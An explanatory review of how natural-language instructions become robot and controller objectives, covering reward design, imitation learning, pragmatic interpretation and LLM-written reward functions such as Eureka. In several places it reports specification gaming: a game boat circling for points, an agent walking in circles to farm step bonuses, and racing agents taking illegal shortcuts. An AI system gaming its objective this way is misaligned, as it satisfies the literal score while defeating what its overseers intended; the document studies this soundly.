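# Whether Natural-Language Instructions Reliably Specify and Produce Intended Controller Behaviour

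## What happens between an instruction and a machine's behaviour?

Natural-language control means telling a machine what to do in an ordinary sentence and letting software work out the motor commands, valve settings or steering angles. The sentence may be as short as "form a cluster" or "pick up the bowl", and the machine may be a robot arm, a heating system or a crowd of simulated cells. Traditionally, an engineer specified in mathematics or code what the machine should achieve. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write prose, code and formulas, can now do part of this work, and some robots take the sentence directly as an input alongside the camera image. Whether the machine does what the speaker intended depends on several steps, each of which can fail even when the others work.

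### Controllers and feedback

A controller selects a system's next action based on sensor readings. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the neural network that moves a robot arm. A policy is a controller that is a learned function from observations to actions.

Most controllers work in a feedback loop, in which they measure, compare the measurement with the target, act, and measure again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), shows why with the example of a robot crossing a grid towards a star. In still air, a fixed list of moves and a rule that assigns a move to every square produce the same path. If wind pushes the robot upwards, a robot following the list makes its remaining moves and misses the star, but one following the rule chooses its next move based on the square it is now in and reaches the star.

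One difficulty with feedback is deciding how strongly to correct an error. The simplest controllers apply a correction proportional to the error, and engineers call the constant of proportionality the gain. A high gain brings the system to its target faster, but Gammelli and colleagues warn that an excessive one amplifies sensor noise and can cause oscillations. A second term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, damps these oscillations.

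Each run of the system produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states x and actions u (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …). The intended behaviour is the set of trajectories that the person who gave the instruction would accept. It is a set because there are many good ways to pick up a bowl. Many bad ways also end with the bowl in the gripper.

### Three ways to learn a controller

In reinforcement learning, a person supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, and an algorithm finds a policy by trial and error. The policy should make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

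r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one exercise in the textbook, a robot on a grid loses one point for every square except the goal. The shortest path maximises the sum, although nobody tells the program to take it. Rewards are hard to write because they specify behaviour indirectly and have to fit all of the designer's preferences into one number. Gammelli and colleagues note that optimisation can exploit a badly chosen reward in undesirable ways.

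Imitation learning starts from recordings of someone doing the task well. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, an algorithm adjusts the policy until its action in each recorded state is close to the demonstrator's. Google's RT-2, a 2023 robot model, learned its arm movements this way. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. Behaviour cloning has a known weakness, which is drift. A small error takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is worse, and the errors compound. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, which runs the half-trained policy, has the expert supply the right action for each state it reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. Another branch of imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning,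 infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then optimises it.

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each finished run, not demonstrations or a reward at every step. In *ZapGPT*, Le, Erickson and colleagues (2025) used it to evolve a neural network that turns a sentence into a field of forces that pushes 50 simulated cells around. They began with five random networks. In each generation, they recombined and slightly altered the current five to make 15 offspring, ran the simulation with all 20, scored the final picture from each run, and kept the best five. After 50 generations, the scores had risen significantly. The method suits problems like this one, where the score comes only at the end and can't be differentiated to find out how to change the network.

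### From the wish to the check

The process has six parts, in order: what the person wants, the instruction they give, the formal objective, the controller, its behaviour, and the check on that behaviour. The formal objective is the reward function, score or logical formula that stands in for the instruction when someone builds the controller.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a shorter version with three levels: what the designer wants, the proxy the designer writes down, and what the system does. Their example is a robot that should move a mug in reasonable time without breaking it or anything else. The proxy might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. It would not penalise the robot for setting the mug down hard enough to crack it. A camera check of only the mug's final position would also pass the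 run.

Three kinds of error have their places along this chain.

- A translation error is a difference between the formal objective and what the person wanted. It can enter when the person leaves something out of the sentence, or when the software (or the engineer) misreads a sentence that was good enough.
- A learning error lies further on, between objective and behaviour: the controller fails to achieve the objective, or to reproduce the demonstrations, that its training used.
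- A measurement error belongs to the check, which passes behaviour the person would reject or fails behaviour the person would accept.

In AI safety, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat in a racing video game that collected points by circling in a harbour instead of finishing the race. The boat was good at collecting points, so the fault was in how the intended goal had been translated into a score. Goal misgeneralisation is a learning error. DeepMind (2022) uses the term for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, and stresses that this can happen even when the training specification was correct.

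Imitation fits the chain awkwardly, because a policy trained on demonstrations has no written objective. The training formula measures only the distance between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, so it doesn't show what "pick up the bowl" means to the robot. *LeRobot* (2026), the paper behind an open-source library for robot learning, counts the absence of reward design as an advantage, and Rudner and Toner describe learning from demonstrations as a way round specification problems. Imitation does avoid badly written rewards, but it seems to solve only half the problem, because the demonstrations may still not show what the instruction asks for. There is no formula in which to spot that mismatch beforehand, so catching it depends on watching the behaviour and on the quality of the check. This is the usual situation in current robotics. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*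 (2025) reports that the vast majority of instruction-following robot models of this type learn by imitation.

### A room at 21 degrees

A heating system is simple enough to show all three errors in numbers. Someone says: "Keep the room at 21 degrees without wasting energy." An engineer or an LLM turns this into a cost for the controller to minimise (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed):

cost = (T − 21)² + c(T − T_out)

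T is the room temperature, T_out the temperature outdoors on a cold day, and c the energy penalty. Both terms look sensible. The first grows as the room departs from 21 degrees in either direction. The second stands for heating, since a building's heat loss in winter depends greatly on the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, according to the US energy laboratory NREL. The sentence supplies the 21 but not c, so whoever writes the formula has to pick a value for c.

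Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives 2(T − 21) + c = 0, so the lowest-cost temperature is T = 21 − c/2, whatever the outdoor temperature. With c = 6, a perfect controller holds the room constantly at 18 degrees. If it is 5 degrees outside, the cost is 9 + 78 = 87 at 18 degrees and 0 + 96 = 96 at the 21 degrees the person asked for. The controller has made no mistake, so the person is cold only because of translation error.

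Better training cannot help, because a better controller would hold the room at 18 degrees more exactly. A smaller c brings the room closer to 21, but only c = 0 gets it there, and then the formula no longer penalises waste. The formula trades the 21 degrees off against energy use, but the person probably meant the temperature to be fixed, and probably used "wasting" to mean things like overshooting the target or heating an empty house.

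Suppose the controller is also badly trained and its gain is too high, so the room swings smoothly between 16 and 20 degrees. This is a learning error, and its size can be calculated from the objective. When the room is d degrees from 18, the objective is exactly d² above its minimum, an excess that averages 2 over this swing. A controller that steadily held 21 degrees would be 9 above the minimum. The swinging controller therefore scores better on the formal objective than the one that does what the person said.

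Last, the check. The controller has its own sensor, but the person judges the result by a thermometer on the wall beside the heater, where it reads three degrees too high. Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency*, a Canadian guide, warns of false readings of this kind from thermostats above air vents or in direct sunlight. The display swings between 19 and 23, the day's average comes out at 21, and the person concludes that the system works. Moving the thermometer would not warm the room by a fraction of a degree, but without moving it nobody would look for the other two faults. (If the controller took its own readings from that thermometer, a steady controller would hold the display at 18 and the room at 15. The bad sensor would then be spoiling the control as well as the check.)

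### Early work on learned rewards

Real systems rarely separate these steps so neatly, but one early experiment comes close. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to take a command and the view from inside a simulated house and return a reward. The commands followed two patterns, "go to X" and "move X to Y", over 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, and the network learned by inverse reinforcement learning from ten demonstrations per task. A common translation error, much like one a person might make, was to reward the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down.

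Fu and colleagues then optimised the same learned rewards in two ways and tested the results in houses not used in training. An exact planner, which computes the best possible policy for a given reward, completed 36.4% of the tasks. Because the planner makes no learning error, its failures come from the reward itself. DQN, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, completed 14.9% on the same rewards when given extra hints computed from full knowledge of the house, and 8.0% without them.

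For comparison, they also fitted a reward directly to the true one. With this much better translation, the planner's success rate rose to 65.7%. DQN without hints could hardly ever find the reward, so its success rate rose by only about one percentage point, to 9.2%.

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, from the same period, also trained a reward model on expert examples, to separate what an instruction requires from how an agent carries it out. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used language only to supplement the task's own reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent received a point for reaching the goal and small bonuses when its actions matched an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Over 15 tasks and 500,000 steps of training, it completed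 1,529 runs on average, against 903 without the bonuses. Goyal and colleagues note that instructions are often incomplete and ambiguous. Their design tolerates this because the bonuses do not change which policy is best. A misread instruction can slow learning, as it did significantly in one of the 15 tasks, but it cannot change the agent's goal. Most later systems gave up this protection and used the instruction to define the task.

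### Five routes from words to controller

Current systems get from the sentence to a controller in five main ways.

1. An LLM writes a reward function as computer code, and reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise it.
2. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together, scores how well pictures of the behaviour match the sentence, and an algorithm such as evolutionary search looks for controllers that score higher.
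3. Software translates the sentence into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events such as "eventually", "always" and "until", and an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies the formula.
4. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a VLM, learns from demonstrations to map camera images and an instruction straight to motor commands.
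5. A general-purpose language model reads a description of the current situation and issues the next command itself.

The routes differ in how much a person can inspect before the machine moves. Someone who knows the notation can read reward code or a logical formula and catch an error equivalent to c = 6 in advance. A VLM gives only a numerical score for each image, so people discover its faults case by case. With a VLA, or a language model that issues commands directly, there is usually no formal objective to inspect, so a misunderstanding first shows in the machine's behaviour.

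## How much of what a person wants does a short instruction say?

A person tells a robot on a grid to go to the square four columns to its right and four rows up. If the robot moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, it can get there by 70 different routes in the minimum of eight moves, and by any number of longer routes. All of them satisfy the instruction. The person may have no preference among the 70 shortest routes, or may want the robot to avoid wet paint in the middle of the floor, but the instruction is the same in both cases. A robot arm reaching for a bowl has far more freedom, because it can vary its path, speed and grip at every instant.

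The intended behaviour is therefore usually a small part of what the words allow. Occasionally it also includes behaviour the words don't allow. For example, a person who says "put the bowl on the shelf" may be happy to have it on the counter if the shelf is full.

### What the words leave open

An unclear reference is the easiest gap to notice. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when robots should act on an instruction, gives the example "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, imagine a surgeon asking a robot for "the vial" when the tray holds both a herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. They collected 22,081 instructions, each tied to one of 703 scanned indoor scenes, and kept only those that three annotators had independently labelled the same way. The annotators found 11,601 of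 them ambiguous. In 46% of these, several objects fitted the name. Others had an adjective such as "large" that suited more than one object, or a phrase such as "to the left of" that depended on the viewpoint. In a fifth of the ambiguous instructions, only the verb was unclear. For example, "deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. These proportions provide little evidence about ordinary speech, since an LLM wrote many of the instructions from templates for each type.

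Scope and order can be unclear even when every object is identifiable. In "close the valves and start the pump after ten minutes", the delay may apply to the pump alone or to the valves as well. "Inspect the tanks and the filters" leaves the order open, which is harmless unless inspecting the filters means shutting off the water to the tanks. (Software that translates instructions into temporal logic has to choose between such readings, because each has its own formula.)

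Other instructions lack a threshold. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example "Move closer to the table" in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*. They call an instruction ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, and vague if it uses a concept without a sharp boundary. Their example is both if the room has several tables. The robot can choose the table from a short list of candidates, but it also needs a distance for "closer", since moving one centimetre would satisfy the words. The instruction in the heating example similarly left out a number, the penalty c.

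People also leave out how a task should be done. "Hand me the scissors" is compatible with offering the blades first, at any speed. Nor do people bother to state constraints such as not running over the cat on the way to the kitchen, which are hard to write down even for someone who tries. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier remark about how difficult it is to quantify how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork.

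Leaving out how to do a task or what to avoid is probably the more dangerous kind of gap, because the instruction still sounds complete. By the definition Ding and colleagues use, "pick up the bowl" is unambiguous in a kitchen with one bowl, since it refers to a single object and the verb has no conflicting readings. A robot could pass an ambiguity-detection test on that instruction and still knock three glasses off the counter while carrying it out.

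### Literal and pragmatic reading

People can communicate in short sentences because listeners infer more than the literal meaning. "I ate some of the cookies" is literally true if the speaker ate every one. Most listeners take it to mean "not all", because someone who had finished them would normally have said so. This is a pragmatic reading, which relies on the speaker's choice of these words over the alternatives.

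The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science, expresses this in three formulas, where u is an utterance and w a possible state of the world:

- literal listener: P(w | u) is spread over the states in which u is true
- speaker: P(u | w) ∝ exp(β U(u, w))
- pragmatic listener: P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) P(w)

U measures how useful the utterance is, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the most useful one. In the standard version, U is the logarithm of the probability a literal listener would assign to the true state. P(w) is the listener's prior belief.

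Suppose a speaker has eaten either all of the cookies or some but not all, with the two states equally likely at first and β = 1. On hearing "some", a literal listener gives each state a probability of 1/2. If the speaker ate all the cookies, the literal listener would assign the true state a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/2 after hearing "some", so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. A speaker who left a few always says "some". On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener therefore gives the state "ate all" a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. With a more careful speaker (β = 3), this probability falls to 1/10.

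### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) adapts this framework to machines that act. The speaker wants the listener to earn high rewards, and values being informative only as a means to that. The setting is mushroom foraging, with nine kinds of mushroom. Each kind has features such as green, blue or spotted, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features. Only the speaker knows these values.

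The speaker can either name a mushroom to pick (an instruction) or state the value of one feature (a description, such as "blue is worth −2"). A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it discards every set of feature values that contradicts the statement and chooses using the sets that remain.

Which is better depends on the listener's autonomy. Sumers and colleagues measure this by the horizon H, the number of choices that the listener will make on the strength of one utterance. The speaker can see only the first patch of mushrooms, so the value of an utterance is

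U = (1/H) × (expected reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in an unknown patch)

At H = 1, the listener is closely supervised and only the visible patch counts. In simulations of this case, instructions earned the highest possible average reward. As H grew, the speaker switched to descriptions, and eventually described a feature that was irrelevant to the visible patch but mattered most elsewhere. For a heating system, "set it to 21" is an instruction and "I mind the cold more than the bill" is a description. Only the description helps to choose c or to decide what to do in a heatwave.

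A pragmatic listener infers which values would have made the speaker's utterance worth saying. To do this, it must either know the speaker's horizon (how far ahead they were thinking) or infer it along with the values. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the immediate situation, so the listener should not generalise far beyond it.

To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from drop-down menus, for a total of 2,772 utterances. Each tourist would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. As the model predicted, participants favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions otherwise. Of the 99 participants, 96 used both.

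Sumers and colleagues then gave these utterances to simulated listeners and measured the average reward in unknown patches. They also measured regret (reward lost compared with the best choices) when each listener went on to learn from 25 choices of its own.

| Listener | Reward in unknown patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
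| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, has the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Taking advice literally was better than having none, and interpreting it pragmatically helped further, mostly with instructions. Inferring the horizon earned slightly more reward than knowing the true one, apparently because participants did not follow the theory exactly. Participants were also more honest than the model, which predicts that speakers will exaggerate (saying "spotted is worth +2" when the truth is +1) whenever doing so steers the listener better. The experiment was much simpler than giving instructions in a kitchen, because participants chose what to say from a list, the listener already knew what every word meant, and each decision was a single step.

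A listener can also do worse by reading too much into an utterance. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which the speaker cared only about the visible patch but the listener assumed a longer horizon. That listener overgeneralised and did worse than one who took the utterance literally. A household robot would make the same mistake if its owner said "put that one in the bin" about a mug and it concluded that the owner dislikes mugs.

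### A stated objective as evidence

The same reasoning applies when the utterance is a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. If the robot later encounters lava and optimises the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

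Write φ for the features of a route, here the number of squares of each terrain, and w for the value of each feature, so that a route is worth w·φ. Let M be the environment that Alice had in mind, and φ̃ the average features of the routes that the robot would take in M if it optimised her stated reward. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour in M is by her true values:

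P(stated reward | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(w | stated reward, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, and β is again how good she is at choosing.

M contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and it would be zero for any other reward Alice might have written. The value w gives to lava is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the features as independent, Alice's reward carries no information about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as before. Her reward does carry information about grass, because a different reward would have sent the robot over more or less of it in M.

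The robot must also use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square, with equal probability, and a detour around one square of it loses four points. A robot that maximises the average reward treats lava as worth zero and drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of several sampled values, which here is −10, so it would take the detour. In their grid simulations, which involved no human designers, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. This held even when its sensors had no category for lava and returned only 50 raw numbers per square. All methods did much worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

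Caution of this kind has a cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold.

The method also requires the robot to have the set of rewards that the designer could have written, a model of how it would have behaved under each, and M. It assumes that the true reward is at least roughly a weighted sum of the features, and that the designer's mistakes are random rather than systematic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) keeps the central idea, modelling a written reward as a proxy for a true one that is too complex to codify exactly. M is hard to supply for spoken instructions. An engineer can provide the test environments, but nobody has a record of the kitchens that a person was picturing when they said "pick up the bowl".

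### Wishes that fit no ordinary reward

Even a listener who understands perfectly what a person wants may be unable to write it as an ordinary (Markov) reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function.

Their simplest case needs two rooms. A robot passes through room A and then room B, and in each it can press a red or a green button. The instruction is "use a different button in each room, either way round". Let V(red, green) be the total reward for pressing red in A and green in B:

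V(red, green) = r_A(red) + γ r_B(green)

The other three policies have totals of the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. Now suppose that both wanted policies are optimal, with value V*. The left side is 2V*. Neither term on the right can exceed V*, since V* is the maximum, so both must equal it. Pressing red twice or green twice is then optimal too, and the reward can't tell the robot to avoid it. Relaxing the demand so that the wanted policies need only beat the unwanted ones doesn't help either, because the left side would then have to be larger than the right.

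If any one acceptable behaviour will do, rewarding red in A and green in B is enough to satisfy the instruction, but this reward omits "either way round". If the green button in room B is stuck, a robot with this reward will still press red in A and then have no good option left. With the full instruction, it would have started with green in A.

In a summary of the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more natural example: "go all the way around the grid clockwise or counterclockwise". Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which its position alone doesn't show.

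Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Because the sets were random rather than based on what people want, this doesn't show how often the problem arises with real instructions. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment or reports that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

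### The reply from memory

The usual reply is that the state contained too little information. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They add a fifth axiom to the four standard axioms of rational choice. It implies that putting the same first step before two futures may shrink the preference between them but can't reverse it. The two-room wish breaks this axiom because green is better in room B if room A was red, but red is better in room B if room A was green.

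If the state in room B includes the button pressed in room A, the conflict disappears, and the designer can give one point for pressing the other button. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with showing that a simple construction of this kind resolves the case. Abel and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2021 and answered that they were asking what a reward can express when the environment and its states are already fixed.

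A reward machine is a systematic way to add the memory. It is a small automaton that changes state when relevant events occur and gives rewards according to its own state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses the example of a miner who must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then go to market, where gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum 1.1. The machine stores only the stage the miner has reached, so standard learning algorithms work on the combined state of the environment and the machine.

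The number of states needed depends on how much of the past matters. Remembering one button at most doubles it. A complete record of 20 rooms with two buttons each has 2²⁰ versions, more than a million. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that storing histories becomes infeasible even at moderate lengths. Bowling and colleagues observe that a fully general history-based reward needs complete memory, which a bounded machine may not have. Reward machines avoid this by remembering only a finite summary, but according to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), they are unsuitable for tasks that require counting, which need a richer kind of monitor.

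*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several rewards at once can characterise any set of deterministic policies without changing the state. In the two rooms, one reward could count red presses and another green presses, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals reached one. The objective is then no longer a single number to maximise, and Bowling and colleagues note that such preferences break at least one of their axioms.

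For most short instructions, working out what the person means is probably a bigger obstacle than expressing it as a reward. Adding one bit of memory fixes the reward in the two-room example, but someone first has to realise that the earlier button matters.

### What the listener has to know

Some of the information that an instruction leaves out is in the surroundings. Sun and colleagues describe a robot planner that responds to "clear the table" by putting a whole apple in the cabinet and requesting more information about a cut one, although the instruction is the same for both. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), the robot starts without a map of the objects around it, so it has to inspect the area, and sometimes move things, before it can work out what the task requires.

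A short instruction leaves out part of what the speaker wants. Two people in the same kitchen can say "clear the table" and mean different things, because one is about to lay it for dinner and the other wants to paint it. Better parsing won't reveal which is meant. A controller could use what it has seen of each person's habits, or it could ask, as some robots now do. If it has only the sentence, it relies on defaults set by whoever wrote the reward, trained the model or recorded the demonstrations.

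## Can a language model turn an instruction into a reward function?

An LLM can turn an instruction into a reward function by writing a short program. The LLM receives the instruction and a description of the environment that lists what the program can measure, such as joint angles or the position of a cup. The program it writes returns a numerical reward at each step, and separate software either trains a controller on that reward or plans actions that score well on it. The LLM then receives the results as text and revises the code, and the cycle repeats, usually a handful of times.

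The code must define success and include enough hints for a learning algorithm to achieve it, and many of the problems come from these hints.

### A reward for walking in circles

Suppose a robot on a grid gets the instruction "pick up the key, open the door and go to the goal". An LLM might write:

```
reward = 0
if the robot reaches the goal:                  reward += 1
if it picks up the key for the first time:      reward += 0.2
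if it opens the door for the first time:        reward += 0.25
if it moves forward:                            reward += 0.02
```

The last line, which looks like harmless encouragement to explore, can give a robot more reward for ignoring the task than for doing it. If a run ends at the goal or after 600 steps, a robot that does the task in 40 steps, 25 of them forward, receives a total reward of 1 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.95. A robot that ignores the key and keeps walking round a small square, three steps forward and then a turn, moves forward 450 times and receives 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, both totals are about 1.5, but a robot learning by trial and error will probably discover the square route much sooner.

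*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an LLM-written reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for each forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

Some bonuses avoid this problem. If Φ(s) is a number for how promising state s is, the bonus for moving from s to s′ can be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, because the robot ends where it began. Goyal and colleagues' bonuses took this form, so they could not change the best policy. An LLM writing free-form code doesn't have to follow this formula, so its bonuses can change which behaviour is best.

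### Filling in a template

The first systems left the LLM less freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a set of simple reward terms in advance, and the LLM GPT-4 only chose the numbers:

R = −Σ wᵢ n(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the difference between a measurement and its target, such as the robot's height minus the desired height. The function n turns this difference into a penalty that is smallest when the difference is zero, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 first described the motion in English by filling in a template, then turned the description into code that set the weights and targets.

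A planner searched a simulation for the sequence of actions with the highest reward over the next short stretch of time, sent the first action to the robot, and planned again from the new state. Because this required no training, a user could watch the result and correct it immediately. In one session, a user got a four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk by giving four successive instructions.

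Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks in simulation, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a dexterous hand. For each task, GPT-4 produced ten rewards and the planner ran each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, an earlier method in which the LLM combines ready-made skills.

Without the English description, GPT-4 often responded to "open the drawer" with a reward for an open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle. Leaving out the hand arguably matches the person's intent more closely, since they only want the drawer open, but it gives the planner no guidance until the drawer starts to move.

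Yu and colleagues also got a real robot arm to push and grasp objects. To do this, they added a reward term for steady movement, because the planner tended to produce manoeuvres in simulation that real hardware could not perform.

### Eureka's fitness function

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, dropped the templates. GPT-4 read the relevant parts of the simulator's source code along with a task description, and wrote whatever reward it liked. The search then ran as follows:

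1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a controller on each of them in simulation.
3. A fitness function F scores the controllers.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions, for a total of 400 per task. Performance fell by 28.6% on average when GPT-4 saw only the scores and not the record of training.

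Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks involving 10 kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from another, or 24 of 29 in total. With a two-stage training scheme, it also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen for many turns in a row. Some of its rewards correlated negatively with the experts' rewards but still worked much better.

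The instruction is only part of the specification, because the search uses F, which people wrote when they built the benchmarks, to choose which reward to keep each round. On the 20 two-handed tasks, F records only whether the task succeeded. If the instruction asked for a gentle walk but F measured speed, GPT-4 might begin with 16 rewards for walking gently, and the search would keep whichever produced the fastest walk.

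The comparison with the experts also uses F to measure performance. The 83% is therefore good evidence that the search finds rewards from which a controller can learn to score well on F, which is useful because a bare success-or-failure signal is often too rare to learn from. But the 83% is weak evidence that either F or the winning reward captured what the sentence meant.

### From simulation to real robots

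A controller can score well in simulation by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for high scores tends to favour rewards without safety terms. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by prompting the LLM for stable, smooth movement as well as the task itself, and the LLM set the balance between the two.

The researchers also varied the simulated physics during training. They first tested the initial controller under different values of friction, motor strength and other properties to find the ranges in which it still worked. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges within those limits, and the researchers trained new controllers in simulations that varied within the narrower ranges. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the tested limits, 15 of 16 controllers were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately triggered its motor protection.

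In the main test, a real four-legged robot had to walk a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. The plain Eureka controller did not walk. The existing human-designed set-up averaged 1.32 metres per second, and the 16 DrEureka controllers averaged 1.66. The best reached 1.83, but Ma and colleagues had no method for picking it before they tried all 16 on the robot.

When both were trained without varied physics, the controller using the DrEureka reward averaged 1.21 metres per second, while the Eureka controller stayed at zero. The safety wording in DrEureka's prompt presumably explains the difference, although luck may have played a part because the comparison used only one reward function from each method.

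In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The best DrEureka controller turned it 9.39 radians, against 3.24 for the human-designed one. DrEureka's controllers averaged 4.67 radians but dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed one never dropped it. The method also produced a controller that walked on a yoga ball, a task with no ready-made reward. It stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a loose strap for support, and for over four minutes outdoors.

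### Racing without a fitness function

For many instructions, F is as hard to write as the reward itself. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to do without F. (The lead author is Michel Ma; Yecheng Jason Ma led Eureka.) Their instruction for a driver in the video game *Gran Turismo 7* was "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

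GPT-4o received a commented list of the game's variables and wrote ten reward functions, and a filter kept five. The researchers used each of the five to train a driver for 300 epochs of 6,000 steps. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, then compared every pair of drivers using game data and up to three minutes of video, and a statistical model ranked the drivers from these ten comparisons. One researcher watched the top driver and wrote comments for the next round. After four rounds, the researchers used the final reward function to train new drivers for 1,500 epochs.

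The filter was meant to save training time by judging a reward before anyone trained on it. It checked whether the reward ranked earlier drivers in the same order as the VLM had:

σ = (2P − N) / N

N is the number of earlier comparisons, and P is the number on which the reward agrees with the VLM. Agreement on 8 out of 10 gives 0.6, and guessing gives about 0. In a separate test, σ needed around 100 comparisons to predict the better driver clearly more often than chance. The main experiment collected only ten per round, so the filter used at most 30, and Ma and colleagues concede that it probably did not help much.

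They compared the full system with two reduced versions, ten runs each. One generated a single reward per round and kept the human comments, similar to an earlier method, Text2Reward. The other kept the five drivers per round but replaced the human comments with an LLM's description of the winner. They also compared the system with a human player who regularly ranks in the top 5% and with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman driver, which was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

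Each driver ran 100 four-lap races, starting last against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. To measure sportsmanship and rule-keeping, Ma and colleagues recorded how long each driver spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the course. They needed the off-course measure because some drivers were gaining places through illegal shortcuts. They trained five copies of GT Sophy and used the worst value on each measure as the limit. A driver over the limits counted as finishing last.

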